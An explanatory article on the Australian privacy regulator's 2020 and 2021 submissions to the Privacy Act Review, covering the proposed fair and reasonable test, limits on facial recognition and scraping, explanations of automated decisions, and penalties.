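# Angelene Falk's submissions to Australia's Privacy Act Review on AI and automated decisions

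## Australian privacy law and the review that began in 2020

Angelene Falk headed Australia's national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), from 2018 to 2024. In December 2020 and December 2021, the OAIC sent the federal Attorney-General's Department submissions on how to rewrite the Privacy Act 1988, the main Australian law on how government and business handle personal information. The submissions cover the whole Act, but four of the OAIC's requests are closely relevant to artificial intelligence: a general duty to handle personal information fairly, limits on facial recognition and other biometric technology, new rules for decisions that computers make or help to make, and stronger penalties.

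### What the Act protects and whom it binds

The Act's duties apply to "personal information". According to the OAIC's guidance *Chapter B Key concepts* (2022), this means any information or opinion about a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable, even if the opinion is wrong. Whether a person is reasonably identifiable depends largely on who holds the information. For example, an agency with access to the registration database can identify a car's owner from its licence plate number. Most other people could not, so the number may not be personal information when they hold it.

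A 2017 court case had made the scope of this definition less clear. In a dispute between the Privacy Commissioner and the telecommunications company Telstra, the Full Federal Court held that information is "about" an individual only if that individual is a subject matter of it. The court did not decide whether the metadata in dispute met this test. The OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2020), the first of the two submissions, records uncertainty among businesses over whether the definition covered device identifiers and similar technical data. The OAIC wanted Parliament to replace "about" with "relates to", and to make clear that the definition covers inferred as well as collected information. This wording matters for AI because much of what a predictive system produces about a person is inference.

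The Act's duties apply to "APP entities", named after the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), the Act's core rules. According to the OAIC's *Rights and responsibilities*, these are Australian Government agencies and organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million. The Act also covers some smaller businesses, including private health providers, credit reporting bodies and businesses that buy or sell personal information. It does not cover most other small businesses, state and territory agencies, public schools, most universities, registered political parties, or media organisations doing journalism under published privacy standards. Employers are exempt in some situations for their records on current and former staff.

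The regulator saw the consequences of these gaps in the complaints it received. In one case from the OAIC's *Part 4 Exemptions*, a business disclosed the personal information of someone in a family violence dispute to the offender, and the person came to fear for their safety. The OAIC could not investigate because the business was too small to be covered by the Act. In another case, an IT provider under the $3 million threshold destroyed evidence of a data breach and refused to cooperate. The first submission therefore asked for the exemptions for small business, employee records and political parties to be removed, each after a transition period.

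### Four principles, and extra protection for sensitive information

The 13 APPs have been in force since March 2014. The OAIC's *Australian Privacy Principles* describes them as principles-based and technology neutral. They set general standards that each organisation adapts to its own business, and they apply to paper files as well as machine-learning systems. Four of them matter most here, and their wording at the time of the review is in the OAIC's *The Australian Privacy Principles* (2014).

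APP 1 deals with governance. An entity must take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure it complies with all the principles. It must also publish a privacy policy that states in general terms what kinds of personal information it collects, how and why it does so, and whether it is likely to send any overseas. The OAIC called this the "bedrock" principle, since an organisation that meets it has the practices and systems it needs to meet the rest. But APP 1 left organisations to choose those practices and systems themselves. A separate 2017 code gave federal agencies, but not private companies, more specific requirements, such as appointing a privacy officer and writing a privacy impact assessment for every high-risk project.

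Under APP 3, a company may collect personal information only where it is reasonably necessary for one or more of the company's functions or activities. An agency may also collect information directly related to its functions. Under the OAIC's guidance, the test is objective, and information that is merely helpful or convenient does not meet it. But necessity is judged against the company's own functions, so a great deal of information can be necessary for a business built on profiling its customers. APP 3 requires fairness only in the means of collection, which must be "lawful and fair".

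APP 5 requires an entity that collects personal information to take reasonable steps to notify the person at or before the time of collection, or as soon as practicable afterwards. This collection notice covers matters such as who is collecting the information, why, what happens if the person does not provide it, and who else usually receives it. Because the entity must take only "such steps (if any) as are reasonable", it can sometimes comply without notifying the person.

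Under APP 6, an entity that collected information for one purpose may not use or disclose it for another unless an exception applies. The exceptions include consent, related purposes that the person would reasonably expect, uses that the law requires or authorises, and certain police and enforcement work.

The Act gives extra protection to "sensitive information", which includes information about a person's health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and criminal record. It also includes biometric templates, which are the measurements a system extracts from a face or fingerprint, and any biometric information meant for automated verification or identification. According to the OAIC's *Facial recognition technology*, a facial image becomes sensitive information when someone uses it to verify or identify a person automatically, though the Act neither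 bans nor specifically permits facial recognition.

In practice, the extra protection for sensitive information rests largely on consent. An entity generally needs the person's consent to collect it and must also show that the information is reasonably necessary, although APP 3 has exceptions for legal authority, enforcement and some health and emergency situations. Under APP 6, a new use of sensitive information that relies on the person's expectations must be *directly* related to the original purpose, while a new use of ordinary information need only be related. Consent may be express or implied, but the OAIC requires that the person is adequately informed, agrees voluntarily, gives consent that is current and specific, and has the capacity to understand it. One of the main disputes in the review was whether people meet those conditions when they click through terms online.

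### AI under the Act, and the European comparison

The OAIC wrote in December 2020 that the Privacy Act already applied to AI technologies that use personal information. It said the existing principles dealt with some of the risks through duties on governance, notice and taking reasonable steps to keep information accurate.

A large insurer might let a program set premiums or refuse cover. APP 3 limits what the insurer may collect about an applicant, APP 5 requires it to notify the applicant of the purposes, and APP 6 restricts later uses of the information. In 2020 the Act had no rule specific to automated decisions, and none of these principles required the insurer to disclose that a program had made the decision, explain the result, or have an employee review it. Parliament added a specific rule only in 2024, and it covers decisions made from 10 December 2026, according to the OAIC's *APP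 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025).

The European Union already had such a rule in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016. The GDPR is the law other countries most often borrow from in this field, and the OAIC quoted Article 22 in full in a footnote to its first submission. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The standard example is a program that rejects a loan application with no person involved. If a bank officer really weighs the application and treats the computer's score as one input, the decision is generally not "solely" automated and the right does not apply.

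Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if European or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still at least let the person get a human to intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use special categories of data, roughly the European counterpart of "sensitive information" in Australian law.

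The OAIC thought Article 22 could be an appropriate starting point for Australia, but advised the review to examine whether every part suited Australian conditions.

### Falk's office, and what is Falk's own

The OAIC is an independent agency that regulates privacy and access to government information. It exists under the Australian Information Commissioner Act 2010, as Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus noted when he named Falk's successor (*Appointment of the Australian Information Commissioner*, 2024). The Information Commissioner runs the agency and sets its strategic direction.

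Falk was both Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner at the time of both submissions. Falk had been the office's deputy commissioner since 2016 and its acting head since March 2018, according to GovTech Review's *Australian Privacy Commissioner named* (2018), and began a three-year appointment to the two posts on 16 August 2018. The government renewed the appointment for three more years a few months before the second submission, according to the OAIC's *Commissioner Falk reappointed* (2021). Falk gave up the privacy post in February 2024, when the office moved to three separate commissioners, and the term as Information Commissioner ended on 15 August 2024.

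Both documents carry Falk's name and titles on the cover, but the text is written in the OAIC's voice, with phrases such as "the OAIC considers" and "we have recommended". It is fair to say that Falk, as the office-holder, issued the submissions and was answerable for their recommendations. There is no evidence of who drafted a given paragraph or whether Falk privately favoured one recommendation over another, so the arguments in them are the OAIC's.

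Public statements are a firmer basis for attributing views to Falk. On 30 October 2020, the day the review opened for comment, the OAIC (2020) released a statement in which Falk named four elements of effective privacy regulation. The submission six weeks later begins with the same four elements in almost the same words. In January 2022 the OAIC (2022) quoted Falk at length on the second submission. Falk called it "unrealistic" to expect people to judge whether every collection of their information is reasonable, and compared a duty of fair handling to a safety standard that a product meets before anyone buys it. Staff often help write press-release quotations, but Falk presented these as Falk's own words.

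### From the competition inquiry to the second submission

The review grew out of a competition inquiry. In its Digital Platforms Inquiry, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, examined how online platforms were affecting advertising and the media. Its final report in 2019 also proposed broad reform of the Privacy Act. The government responded on 12 December 2019 by announcing a review of the Act (MinterEllison, *Release of the Privacy Act Review Issues Paper*, 2020). The Attorney-General's Department (2020) accepted that the problems the ACCC had raised extended beyond digital platforms, so the review covered the rest of the economy too.

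The Attorney-General's Department ran the review itself. Under its *Privacy Act Review Terms of Reference* (2020), work would start in October 2020, and the public would see the final report only after the government had considered it. The terms also listed earlier studies for the department to consider, including a 2008 Australian Law Reform Commission report on privacy. The OAIC had an advisory role and could press for changes to the law, but the department would write the proposals and the government would choose among them.

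On 30 October 2020 the department published an Issues Paper with 68 questions and asked for answers by 29 November. It received 200 submissions. The OAIC's submission, dated 11 December 2020, made 70 recommendations, and the OAIC (2020) set out all of them on its website. The submission had four aims: Australian rules that work alongside privacy laws overseas, real choice and control for individuals, greater accountability for organisations, and modern enforcement tools for the regulator.

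The OAIC based its arguments on public opinion as well as law. Its 2020 survey of community attitudes found that 83% of Australians wanted the government to do more to protect their data. Trust in companies had fallen by 13% since 2007, and trust in federal departments by 14%. Such surveys are much weaker evidence for any particular legal remedy than for public unease.

The OAIC also argued that individual choice cannot prevent some harms. Developers can train a predictive tool on many people's personal information, then use it to make decisions about someone whose information was never in the training data. That person had no say in this, and the privacy loss to each person who did supply data may be small. A law that works mainly by informing individuals and asking for their agreement does little to prevent such harm. The OAIC therefore asked Parliament to recognise a public interest in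 privacy in the Act's statement of objects, alongside each individual's interest. Changing the objects would not by itself stop any practice, but it could affect how courts and the regulator interpret the operative rules.

In October 2021, the department published a Discussion Paper that turned the previous year's questions into proposals and options. The OAIC replied on 23 December 2021 with what it called a "further submission" (OAIC, 2021) and announced the reply on 18 January 2022. No separate OAIC submission to the review from 2022 has been found.

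The OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2021) covers AI at greater length than its 2020 submission, which dealt with the subject in a few pages of a chapter on fairness. The 2021 submission has 28 parts, including one on automated decision-making and another on practices that the law should restrict or prohibit. By then the OAIC had also decided that the whole scheme should centre on a duty to collect, use and disclose personal information fairly and reasonably, which it called "a new keystone of the Privacy Act".

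## The fair and reasonable test and the limits proposed on biometrics

The OAIC began its case for this duty with how people deal with privacy policies. According to the OAIC's *Part 5 notice and consent* (2020), 69% of Australians in its 2020 survey did not read the policies on websites. The main reasons were length (77%) and complexity (52%). Only 37% were confident that they understood the policies they did read.

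### Why the OAIC did not ask for more consent

Better drafting could help only so much, because a notice short enough for most people to read leaves out important consequences. Even if every notice were clear, nobody would have time to read one from each organisation that handles their information. The OAIC added that AI tools can make decisions with serious effects in ways that people cannot see and that the organisation may struggle to explain.

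Consent has its own weaknesses. Large social media platforms, search engines and online shops typically offer all-or-nothing terms, so people who depend on them have little choice. Studies cited by the OAIC suggest that people give too much weight to getting a service immediately and too little to privacy risks that may arise later. People also cannot know, when they hand over information, what a company will later infer by combining it with other data.

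The OAIC advised against requiring consent more often. If a business needed consent even for routine tasks, such as sending records to an accountant, people would face many more requests and take each one less seriously. The OAIC preferred clearer notices, stricter conditions for valid consent, and limits that apply whatever a person has agreed to.

The Australian Privacy Foundation (2022), a civil society group, supported such limits by pointing to the history of contract law. Nineteenth-century law largely treated a signature as final, assuming that both parties could look after themselves. Twentieth-century consumer and unfair-contract laws dropped that assumption because stronger parties were dictating terms that weaker ones could not understand. The foundation wanted the same change in privacy law.

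### A rule that consent could not override

The Act's one existing fairness rule, APP 3.5, covers only how information is collected. It prohibits deception, for example, but not collection for unfair purposes. APP 6, which governs later use and disclosure, has no equivalent rule.

The OAIC (2020) illustrated the gap with a flashlight app that secretly collected personal information, including users' locations, and shared it with advertisers. The secret collection may have breached APP 3. But the disclosure may not have clearly breached APP 6, which lets an organisation disclose information for the primary purpose for which it was collected, because the app's purpose was to supply advertisers. In another example, a company defines its purpose as publishing people's addresses and photos so that others can target them. The OAIC thought this would probably comply with APP 6 even if it led to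 stalking.

Recommendation 37 of the 2020 submission would have closed the gap by adding one sentence to each principle. Under APP 3, collection "must be fair and reasonable in the circumstances, even if an individual consents". APP 6 would apply the same rule to use and disclosure. The maker of the flashlight app would then have had to justify both collecting and sharing the data, even if users had tapped "I agree". The OAIC also suggested, as an alternative, a statutory duty of care to protect people from harm caused by the use of their information, but it preferred the fairness rule.

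Consumer law already prohibited misleading conduct and unfair contract terms, but the OAIC argued that these protections would miss many privacy problems. Privacy policies are not meant to be contracts, and a company that buys data from another company may have no dealings with the people the data is about. A practice can also be unfair even if the company is completely open about it.

The commissioner has little power to question whether a company's business model is legitimate. The OAIC wrote that the new rule might stop some bad practices but was unlikely to resolve the underlying question of whether business models built on extensive data collection were acceptable to Australians. It left that judgement to the government, which could ban particular practices.

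### Eight factors, weighed together

The 2020 submission suggested four factors for judging what is fair and reasonable. The department's Discussion Paper took up the idea and listed seven. In its reply, the OAIC kept six of these, dropped one and added two, which gave the following eight:

- whether the person would reasonably expect the handling
- the kinds of information, its sensitivity and its amount
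- whether the person faces a foreseeable risk of unjustified harm
- whether the handling is reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions or activities
- whether the loss of privacy is in proportion to the benefits
- for a child's information, whether the handling is in the child's best interests
- whether the handling is lawful
- whether it will foreseeably affect the public interest in privacy.

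The OAIC wanted organisations and courts to weigh these factors together. It opposed making each factor a separate requirement, partly because some do not apply in every case. For example, the best interests of the child are irrelevant to most information about adults. Weighing the factors also allows for differences in context. A bank's fraud check, for instance, might surprise a customer and still be fair if the bank uses little information and the check prevents serious losses.

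Some of the factors would extend existing rules. APP 3, for example, limits collection to what is necessary, but APP 6 has no such limit on use or disclosure. Proportionality would become an explicit consideration, and the OAIC wanted the bill's explanatory memorandum to list the matters relevant to it: how far the handling intrudes on personal affairs, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at similar cost, and what the organisation has done to reduce the loss of privacy.

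The OAIC cited a 2021 opinion by the UK's privacy regulator on live facial recognition in public places as an example of how a flexible fairness rule can apply to new technology. The UK regulator considered necessity and proportionality, but also whether the technology worked, how accurate it was and whether it was biased. An inaccurate face-matching system could therefore fail a fairness test even if no statute set an accuracy standard for such systems.

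The OAIC dropped transparency as a separate factor because it feared that listing it would suggest that a company could make a harmful practice fair by disclosing it. Transparency would still matter under the factor on reasonable expectations. A clear notice can help to show that people expected a practice, while a vague or overlong one counts against the company.

The OAIC added lawfulness because it wanted the new test to absorb APP 3.5, which already requires lawful collection. It added the public interest in privacy to cover harm to groups and society. Its example was large-scale targeting of individuals with political content, which could affect how people take part in democracy even if the effect on each person is small.

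Apart from APP 3.5, the existing rules on collection, use and disclosure would stay, and the new test would apply on top of them. A retailer that wanted to reuse customer data because customers would expect it would still have to meet the current conditions in APP 6, and would also have to show that the reuse was fair and reasonable overall. The OAIC gave a good reason for keeping both layers. Under APP 3, an organisation may not collect information that fails the necessity requirement, whereas necessity would be only one factor in the new test and others could outweigh it. The GDPR similarly requires an organisation to have a legal basis, such as consent, and to process the data fairly. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*, the government's 2026 draft bill would instead replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a new framework built around the test.

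Under the OAIC's version of the test, valid consent could help an organisation show that a practice was fair, but the organisation could not use consent to "consent out" of it.

### Objections from business and civil society

The employers' association Ai Group objected more to the reform package as a whole than to this test. In its *Review of the Privacy Act 1988* (2022), the group complained that the department had published neither a regulatory impact statement nor a timetable, and asked for a long transition. It also warned against importing parts of the GDPR without the qualifications and exceptions that make it workable. IAB Australia, which represents the digital advertising industry, agreed that consumers suffered from consent fatigue but had concerns about the department's approach to reducing it.

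Ai Group wanted to keep the Act's flexible, principles-based approach, and the fair and reasonable test fits that approach. But flexibility makes it harder for a company to know in advance what the law permits. The OAIC answered that "fair" and "reasonable" were already familiar in law, that the listed factors would guide their interpretation, and that its guidance and rulings, and court judgments, would clarify them over time. This answer is reasonable for the long run, but in the first years companies would have to weigh eight factors with few decided cases to help them.

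The OAIC said in 2020 that the test would adapt to each organisation's circumstances and would significantly affect only the small number whose practices were unfair or unreasonable. In 2021 it added that keeping the existing principles would spare organisations from learning a whole new framework, and that companies that protected privacy would no longer be at a disadvantage against those that did not. It gave no figures for its claim that few organisations would be significantly affected, and that claim is hard to reconcile with its own account of an economy in which many businesses make money from extensive data collection. Ai Group's request for a proper cost-benefit assessment was fair.

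Civil society groups wanted the reforms to go further. The Australian Privacy Foundation called the fair and reasonable test "long overdue" but feared that disputes over how to interpret its broad factors would leave abusive practices in place. It also asked for standardised terms and a list of banned uses, and had little faith in the OAIC's guidance, which it said had "traditionally harmonised down rather than up". The consumer group CHOICE wanted a fair use test and a duty on companies to act in the best interests of the people whose data they hold. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch argued in its *Submission* (Floreani, 2022) that the reforms would have limited effect unless the Act also recognised a right to privacy.

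### From "no-go zones" to restricted and prohibited practices

The OAIC agreed with the foundation that some practices needed specific rules. In 2020 it had proposed full or partial bans that would apply even if people had consented. It called these "no-go zones", a term also used by Canada's privacy regulator, and suggested five: profiling or targeting children, inappropriate surveillance through people's own devices, scraping personal information from online platforms, handling location information, and certain uses of AI to make decisions about individuals. Facial recognition was not on the list. Other high-risk activities would be "proceed with caution" zones, where organisations would have extra duties.

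The 2021 Discussion Paper turned the cautionary zones into "restricted practices" and offered two options. The first would require organisations to identify and reduce the privacy risks themselves. The second would give people more notices, consent requests or opt-out rights. The OAIC chose the first, in keeping with its view that individuals should not carry the burden.

Large-scale handling of sensitive information would be one of the restricted practices. A company planning a large database of health records would first need to identify the risks, probably through a privacy impact assessment, and then reduce them, for example by collecting less, removing identifying details or asking for consent. If it could not reduce the risks to a reasonable level, the project would fail the fair and reasonable test and could not go ahead. The OAIC's list also included large-scale use of location data,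 the sale of personal information on any scale, and automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The OAIC wanted periodic independent audits of these practices and the power to write binding codes for them. The Australian Privacy Foundation wanted checks before a practice began. Organisations would notify the OAIC and commission an independent assessment, and the OAIC would review it and could block the practice. This would protect better against companies that underestimate their own risks, but the OAIC would need enough staff to review every case.

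The OAIC also opposed the foundation's proposal to classify location data as sensitive information, and it opposed the same change for financial information. Requiring consent would achieve little for financial details, because people often have no real choice about sharing them. The OAIC thought that the fairness test would protect both kinds of information better, and that the restricted-practice rules would help protect location data.

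The OAIC proposed outright prohibitions on practices whose risks an organisation could not adequately reduce. It wanted them in legislation because its guidance is not enforceable. Regulations could set narrow public-interest exceptions, including who may use them and what they may do with the information. By then, the OAIC had moved location data and automated decisions from its list of proposed bans to the restricted practices, and had added unlawful handling of personal information and the commercial use of automated biometric identification to the bans.

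### Facial recognition and other biometrics

Biometric systems recognise people by features such as the face, voice, fingerprints or way of walking. People generally cannot change these features, and systems can also use them to estimate traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. The OAIC was particularly concerned about systems that can collect biometric information from everyone who enters a space, often without their knowledge. Notices and consent offer little protection there. The OAIC also warned that the technology could be inaccurate or biased, and that wider access to it could help stalkers.

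The department proposed making any handling of biometric data a restricted practice. The OAIC objected that this would probably cover every company that keeps headshots. The OAIC focused instead on how a system uses the data. In one-to-many matching, a system compares an unknown person with a database to identify them, as when a camera picks out someone in a crowd. In one-to-one matching, it compares a person with information already held about that person, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking.

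The OAIC recommended banning commercial one-to-many matching, with limited public interest exceptions. It argued that such matching would "rarely be reasonably necessary or proportionate" to the risks. One-to-one matching was generally less intrusive, and the OAIC said only that a different approach might be appropriate for it. Its final list of restricted practices had no separate entry for biometrics, though one-to-one checks on large numbers of people would presumably count as large-scale use of sensitive information.

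The proposed ban did not cover government. The OAIC accepted that public agencies' use of biometrics could also pose significant risks, but thought that law enforcement or public safety might justify that use. It noted that the government had already done significant work on national face-matching systems, including one for driver licences.

These distinctions broadly matched public opinion. In the OAIC's 2020 survey, 66% of Australians were reluctant to provide biometric information to a business, organisation or government agency. Their answers depended heavily on the use:

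| Use | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of facial recognition and video surveillance to identify suspects | 58% | 23% |
| Verifying identity for government services | 53% | 25% |
| Day-to-day banking | 49% | 29% |
| Shopping in a retail store | 25% | 52% |

The survey is better evidence on who may use biometrics than on which techniques they may use. The question about shops did not distinguish between paying with a fingerprint and using a camera to scan everyone at the door. Public support for police use does not show that a particular police system is accurate or proportionate.

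Other bodies proposed different limits. In May 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended a specific law on facial recognition and other biometric technology. Until that law was in place, it wanted a moratorium on federal, state and territory governments using the technology in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or where the risk to human rights was high, as in policing. A month later, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on using AI to automatically recognise human features in publicly accessible spaces. They were responding to a proposed EU law that would have restricted only real-time identification by police, with exceptions such as searches for missing children.

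As the OAIC described them, the three proposals would have applied in different cases. If a supermarket used cameras to match shoppers' faces against a watchlist, the European ban would apply, and so would the OAIC's unless the supermarket qualified for an exception. The Human Rights Commission's moratorium would not, because it covered only governments. If police used the same technology in the street, the European ban and probably the moratorium would apply, but the OAIC's ban would not. The OAIC thus asked for tough limits on business and left the hardest questions about police use for later. In its response to the review, the government agreed to consider enhanced risk assessments for facial recognition, according to Clayton Utz's *The Australian Government's response to the Privacy Act review*.

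### Two rulings and the proposed ban on scraping

Falk had ruled on facial recognition twice in the months before the second submission. One ruling, on 29 September 2021, was against the convenience store chain 7-Eleven over its use of the technology. The OAIC later cited this ruling to show that proportionality already mattered when applying APP 3's limits on collection, which supported making proportionality a factor in the new test.

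The other ruling, in October 2021, followed a joint investigation with the UK regulator into Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company. Falk found that Clearview had interfered with people's privacy, including by indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet for its recognition tools. More broadly, Falk warned that people may feel less free if they believe such a company is watching them. The two rulings set out what counts as biometric information and a biometric template. The OAIC relied on them when it advised against fixed definitions in the Act, because new technology could make such definitions outdated.

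Falk made both rulings under the existing Act, but the OAIC still saw a need for new bans. It argued that an investigation usually starts after a company has collected the information, while a clear prohibition can stop the collection beforehand.

This matters especially for scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. People may never learn it has happened, so they cannot protect themselves against the identity theft, phishing or face databases that may follow. Even if they posted the information publicly, they may not have expected anyone to use it in these ways. The OAIC proposed banning the scraping of personal information from online platforms and other appropriate websites, with possible exceptions for journalism, research, search engines and cases that specific legislation allows.

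It also wanted platforms and other appropriate websites to take reasonable steps to prevent scraping. Regulators cannot always identify the scraper, but a platform may be able to limit how much anyone can copy from its site. The ban's effect would depend heavily on how its exceptions were worded, because search engines also copy web pages automatically and a company building a face database might describe its work as research.

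## Explaining automated decisions and enforcing the Act

The OAIC's 2020 list of practices to ban in full or in part included "certain uses of AI technology to make decisions about individuals", but did not specify which uses. In Recommendation 41, the OAIC asked for additional rights specific to AI processing of personal information, but did not define them. They might work as a partial ban, or as extra duties on organisations that use AI. The OAIC did not choose between letting people refuse an automated decision, letting them have a person review it, and merely telling them about it.

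The OAIC had some reason to wait. It wanted the review to draw on overseas experience, the Australian Human Rights Commission's unfinished work on AI and human rights, and the AI action plan that the industry department was still preparing. Even so, Recommendation 41 gave very little guidance to anyone drafting a bill.

In the OAIC's 2020 survey, 84% of Australians thought people should have a right to know if a decision affecting them was made using AI. The survey also found that 78% believed people should be told what factors and personal information the algorithm uses, and how it weights them, when AI makes or helps make a decision.

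### The trouble with "solely"

The OAIC thought the word "solely" made Article 22 of the GDPR too narrow, because an organisation could avoid the rule by adding a token human step. Suppose a lender's program recommends rejecting 300 loan applications and an employee clicks "confirm" on each after a few seconds. The lender can argue that a person made every decision. European guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful, so the lender might lose, but someone would first have to establish what the employee did before clicking. Canada's privacy commissioner had already recommended, for similar reasons, that an AI right leave out the words "solely" and "exclusively".

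The OAIC preferred the Human Rights Commission's term, "AI-informed decision-making". It covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and that AI materially assisted in making. The lender's 300 rejections would qualify whether or not anyone clicked "confirm". A rejection by a loan officer who read the whole file would also qualify if the program's score materially helped the officer decide.

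This wording closes the loophole, but somebody must now decide how much help is "material". A similar argument continues over the rule Parliament eventually passed. That rule also covers a program that does something "substantially and directly" related to a decision (Clarke, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The Governance Institute's *OAIC Automated Decision Making privacy reforms* (2026) asked the OAIC to adopt the EU definition of "human involvement", and to count a system's output only if it "directly and substantially" helped a human reach the decisive outcome.

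Whether a decision is "AI-informed" also depends on what counts as AI. A short program that rejects every applicant below a set income might not count, although its effect on the applicant is the same. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on the Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2022), from a group of technology law researchers, questioned why the rule should be limited to automated decisions. The researchers argued that people generally worry about decisions driven by data, which a human using statistical methods can also make. This is a good objection, because a clerk who looks up a risk score in a printed table can treat an applicant just as unfairly as a program can, though a program can do it to far more people.

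### Which effects are significant

The phrase "similarly significant" had caused uncertainty in Europe, so the OAIC looked to draft privacy bills in Minnesota, New York and Washington State. These gave examples of significant effects: denial of financial and lending services, housing, insurance, education enrolment, employment opportunities or health care, and effects in criminal justice. By 2021 the American bills had added basic necessities such as food and water, and the OAIC suggested Australia might add social security. It was content for the list to go in either the Act or the explanatory memorandum, with its own guidance providing the detail.

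It matters that the list was only illustrative, because most of its examples are denials. An insurer that doubles someone's premium has not denied them insurance, so that person would have to rely on the general words.

The OAIC admitted a larger gap, which was that the threshold would probably miss many cases of targeted online content, including advertisements, job postings, news articles and political material. If a program shows an advertisement for a well-paid job mainly to men, a woman who never sees it has no rejection to complain about. The OAIC said that covering such algorithms would need a broader definition, but did not propose one. In 2021 it relied on other measures for targeted advertising, including the fair and reasonable test, privacy-protective default settings and a planned code for online platforms. The problem remains, and the OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), on how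 to apply the enacted rule, includes a discriminatory targeted job advertisement among its fictional "edge cases".

### From a line in a privacy policy to an explanation

The 2021 Discussion Paper proposed that privacy policies state whether an organisation will use personal information in automated decision-making (ADM) with a legal or similarly significant effect. The OAIC supported this in principle, but noted that people who read the policy would learn only that such decisions may take place. Its survey had found that most Australians do not read privacy policies.

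Recommendation 64 was that privacy policies and the collection notices required by APP 5 should include "a meaningful explanation" of automated decisions. The explanation could cover the types of personal information used, how the system weights them and, where appropriate, how any rating given to a person relates to other information or decisions. A collection notice would bring the explanation to people's attention when they hand over their information, which a website policy usually does not do.

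The OAIC took the idea from credit reporting. A 2021 bill amended the Privacy Act's rules on credit ratings, which credit reporting bodies ordinarily produce by automated means. Under these changes, a person who asks for information that includes their rating must receive:

- the rating itself
- the particular credit information that produced it
- the relative weight of that information
- the other ratings on the scale, and how the person's rating compares with them.

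The OAIC also pointed to explanation rules in the GDPR and in a Californian law due to start in 2023, and to a proposal in Canada. Companies that already followed such laws overseas might find an Australian version cheaper to comply with.

### Whether a general notice can explain a particular decision

Under the credit rules, a credit reporting body responds to an individual after it has calculated that person's rating. The OAIC's proposal relies instead on privacy policies, which are the same for everybody, and collection notices, which usually arrive before there is any decision to explain.

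A lender might score applicants out of 100, with up to 50 points for repayment history, 30 for income and 20 for time in the current job, and lend to anyone who scores at least 60. A notice could set out these rules, but an applicant rejected with a score of 55 still would not know the score, or that the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment. Under the credit-rating model, the applicant would see the rating and the information behind it, and could spot the mistake.

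Even the general part of an explanation is harder to write for machine learning, because how much one piece of information matters may depend on all the others. A single list of weights can therefore be misleading.

Other parts of the 2021 submission would have helped the rejected applicant. The OAIC said that people could already use their right of access under APP 12 to request information an organisation had inferred about them. It also supported a proposal that organisations summarise, on request, any personal information that an ordinary reader could not readily understand. The applicant could combine the lender's notice with an access request to try to work out what happened. But this leaves the work to the individual, and the lender might withhold the score under the Act's exception for evaluative information connected with a commercially sensitive decision-making process.

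A general notice is still useful because it lets regulators and journalists see what a system is supposed to do, and it may deter some customers from applying. But it does not explain individual decisions, and the OAIC would have done better to copy the whole credit-rating rule, including the personal answer on request.

In Recommendation 65, the OAIC asked the review to consider requiring more technical information that would help people contest decisions. The body of the submission suggested providing this on request. In 2020 the OAIC had accepted that people might need an expert to make use of such information, and that companies might need exceptions to protect trade secrets. These exceptions would be hard to define. The weights in a scoring system may be commercially valuable, yet Recommendation 64 suggested that companies put them in documents that competitors can read.

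An explanation is only a first step, and none of the four recommendations on ADM in 2021 would have given people a right to have a human review the decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes does. The UNSW Allens Hub argued that transparency would not solve the privacy problem, because machine learning encourages organisations to collect, share and combine more data.

### Anonymised data and training

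The Privacy Act generally stops applying to customer records once an organisation removes the identifying details, and the organisation can then use the records to build an automated decision-making (ADM) system. The OAIC wanted privacy policies to disclose that an organisation may anonymise personal information and use it for purposes that the original collection would not have allowed. It gave training ADM systems as an "important example".

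Falk did not want the law to require irreversible anonymisation in every case, because the cost might discourage organisations from anonymising data at all. To manage the remaining risk, she proposed requiring organisations to keep anonymised data secure. They would also be banned from trying to re-identify people in data they had received in anonymised form, with exceptions for purposes such as security research, and would have to report some data breaches where re-identification was likely to cause serious harm.

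The UNSW Allens Hub gave a deliberately far-fetched example of why the risk of re-identification never quite disappears. Someone who knows the gender of every Australian adult except one can work out that person's gender from the national totals. The OAIC's extra duties fit this view of anonymity as a matter of degree. But a disclosure in a privacy policy would not let anyone keep their records out of the training data.

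### The "serious or repeated" threshold

Under the rules in force in 2020, a company that broke a duty to explain its decisions would have faced a fine only if the commissioner applied to a court under section 13G of the Act and proved a serious or repeated interference with privacy. "Interference with privacy" is the Act's term for a breach of its rules that affects an individual. The commissioner could also accept an enforceable undertaking, seek an injunction or make a formal ruling called a determination, which can require a company to change its conduct or pay compensation. Falk's 2021 rulings on facial recognition at 7-Eleven and Clearview were determinations.

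The OAIC (2020) complained that this allowed penalties only for "the most egregious conduct", and gave three examples of cases that might fall short:

- a data breach involving a very large set of personal information, none of it sensitive
- mishandled information where nobody can establish the harm because the company kept poor records
- some failures to tell people about a data breach as soon as practicable.

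The second example is the most troubling, because bad record-keeping would actually help the company to avoid a penalty.

In 2021 the OAIC also argued that section 13G required the commissioner to prove a breach was serious or repeated before a court could impose a penalty, even though courts already consider the nature and extent of a breach when setting the penalty. Australia's competition and financial regulators did not have to prove this under several of their main penalty provisions.

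The Discussion Paper proposed to keep section 13G for the worst cases and add two lower tiers, a smaller penalty for any interference with privacy and another for minor, clearly defined breaches. The OAIC wanted to repeal section 13G and have a single penalty for any interference, with the same maximum that a draft Online Privacy Bill proposed for section 13G. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' *Online Privacy Bill and Privacy Act Discussion Paper*, that maximum was $10 million, three times the benefit obtained, or 10% of annual domestic turnover.

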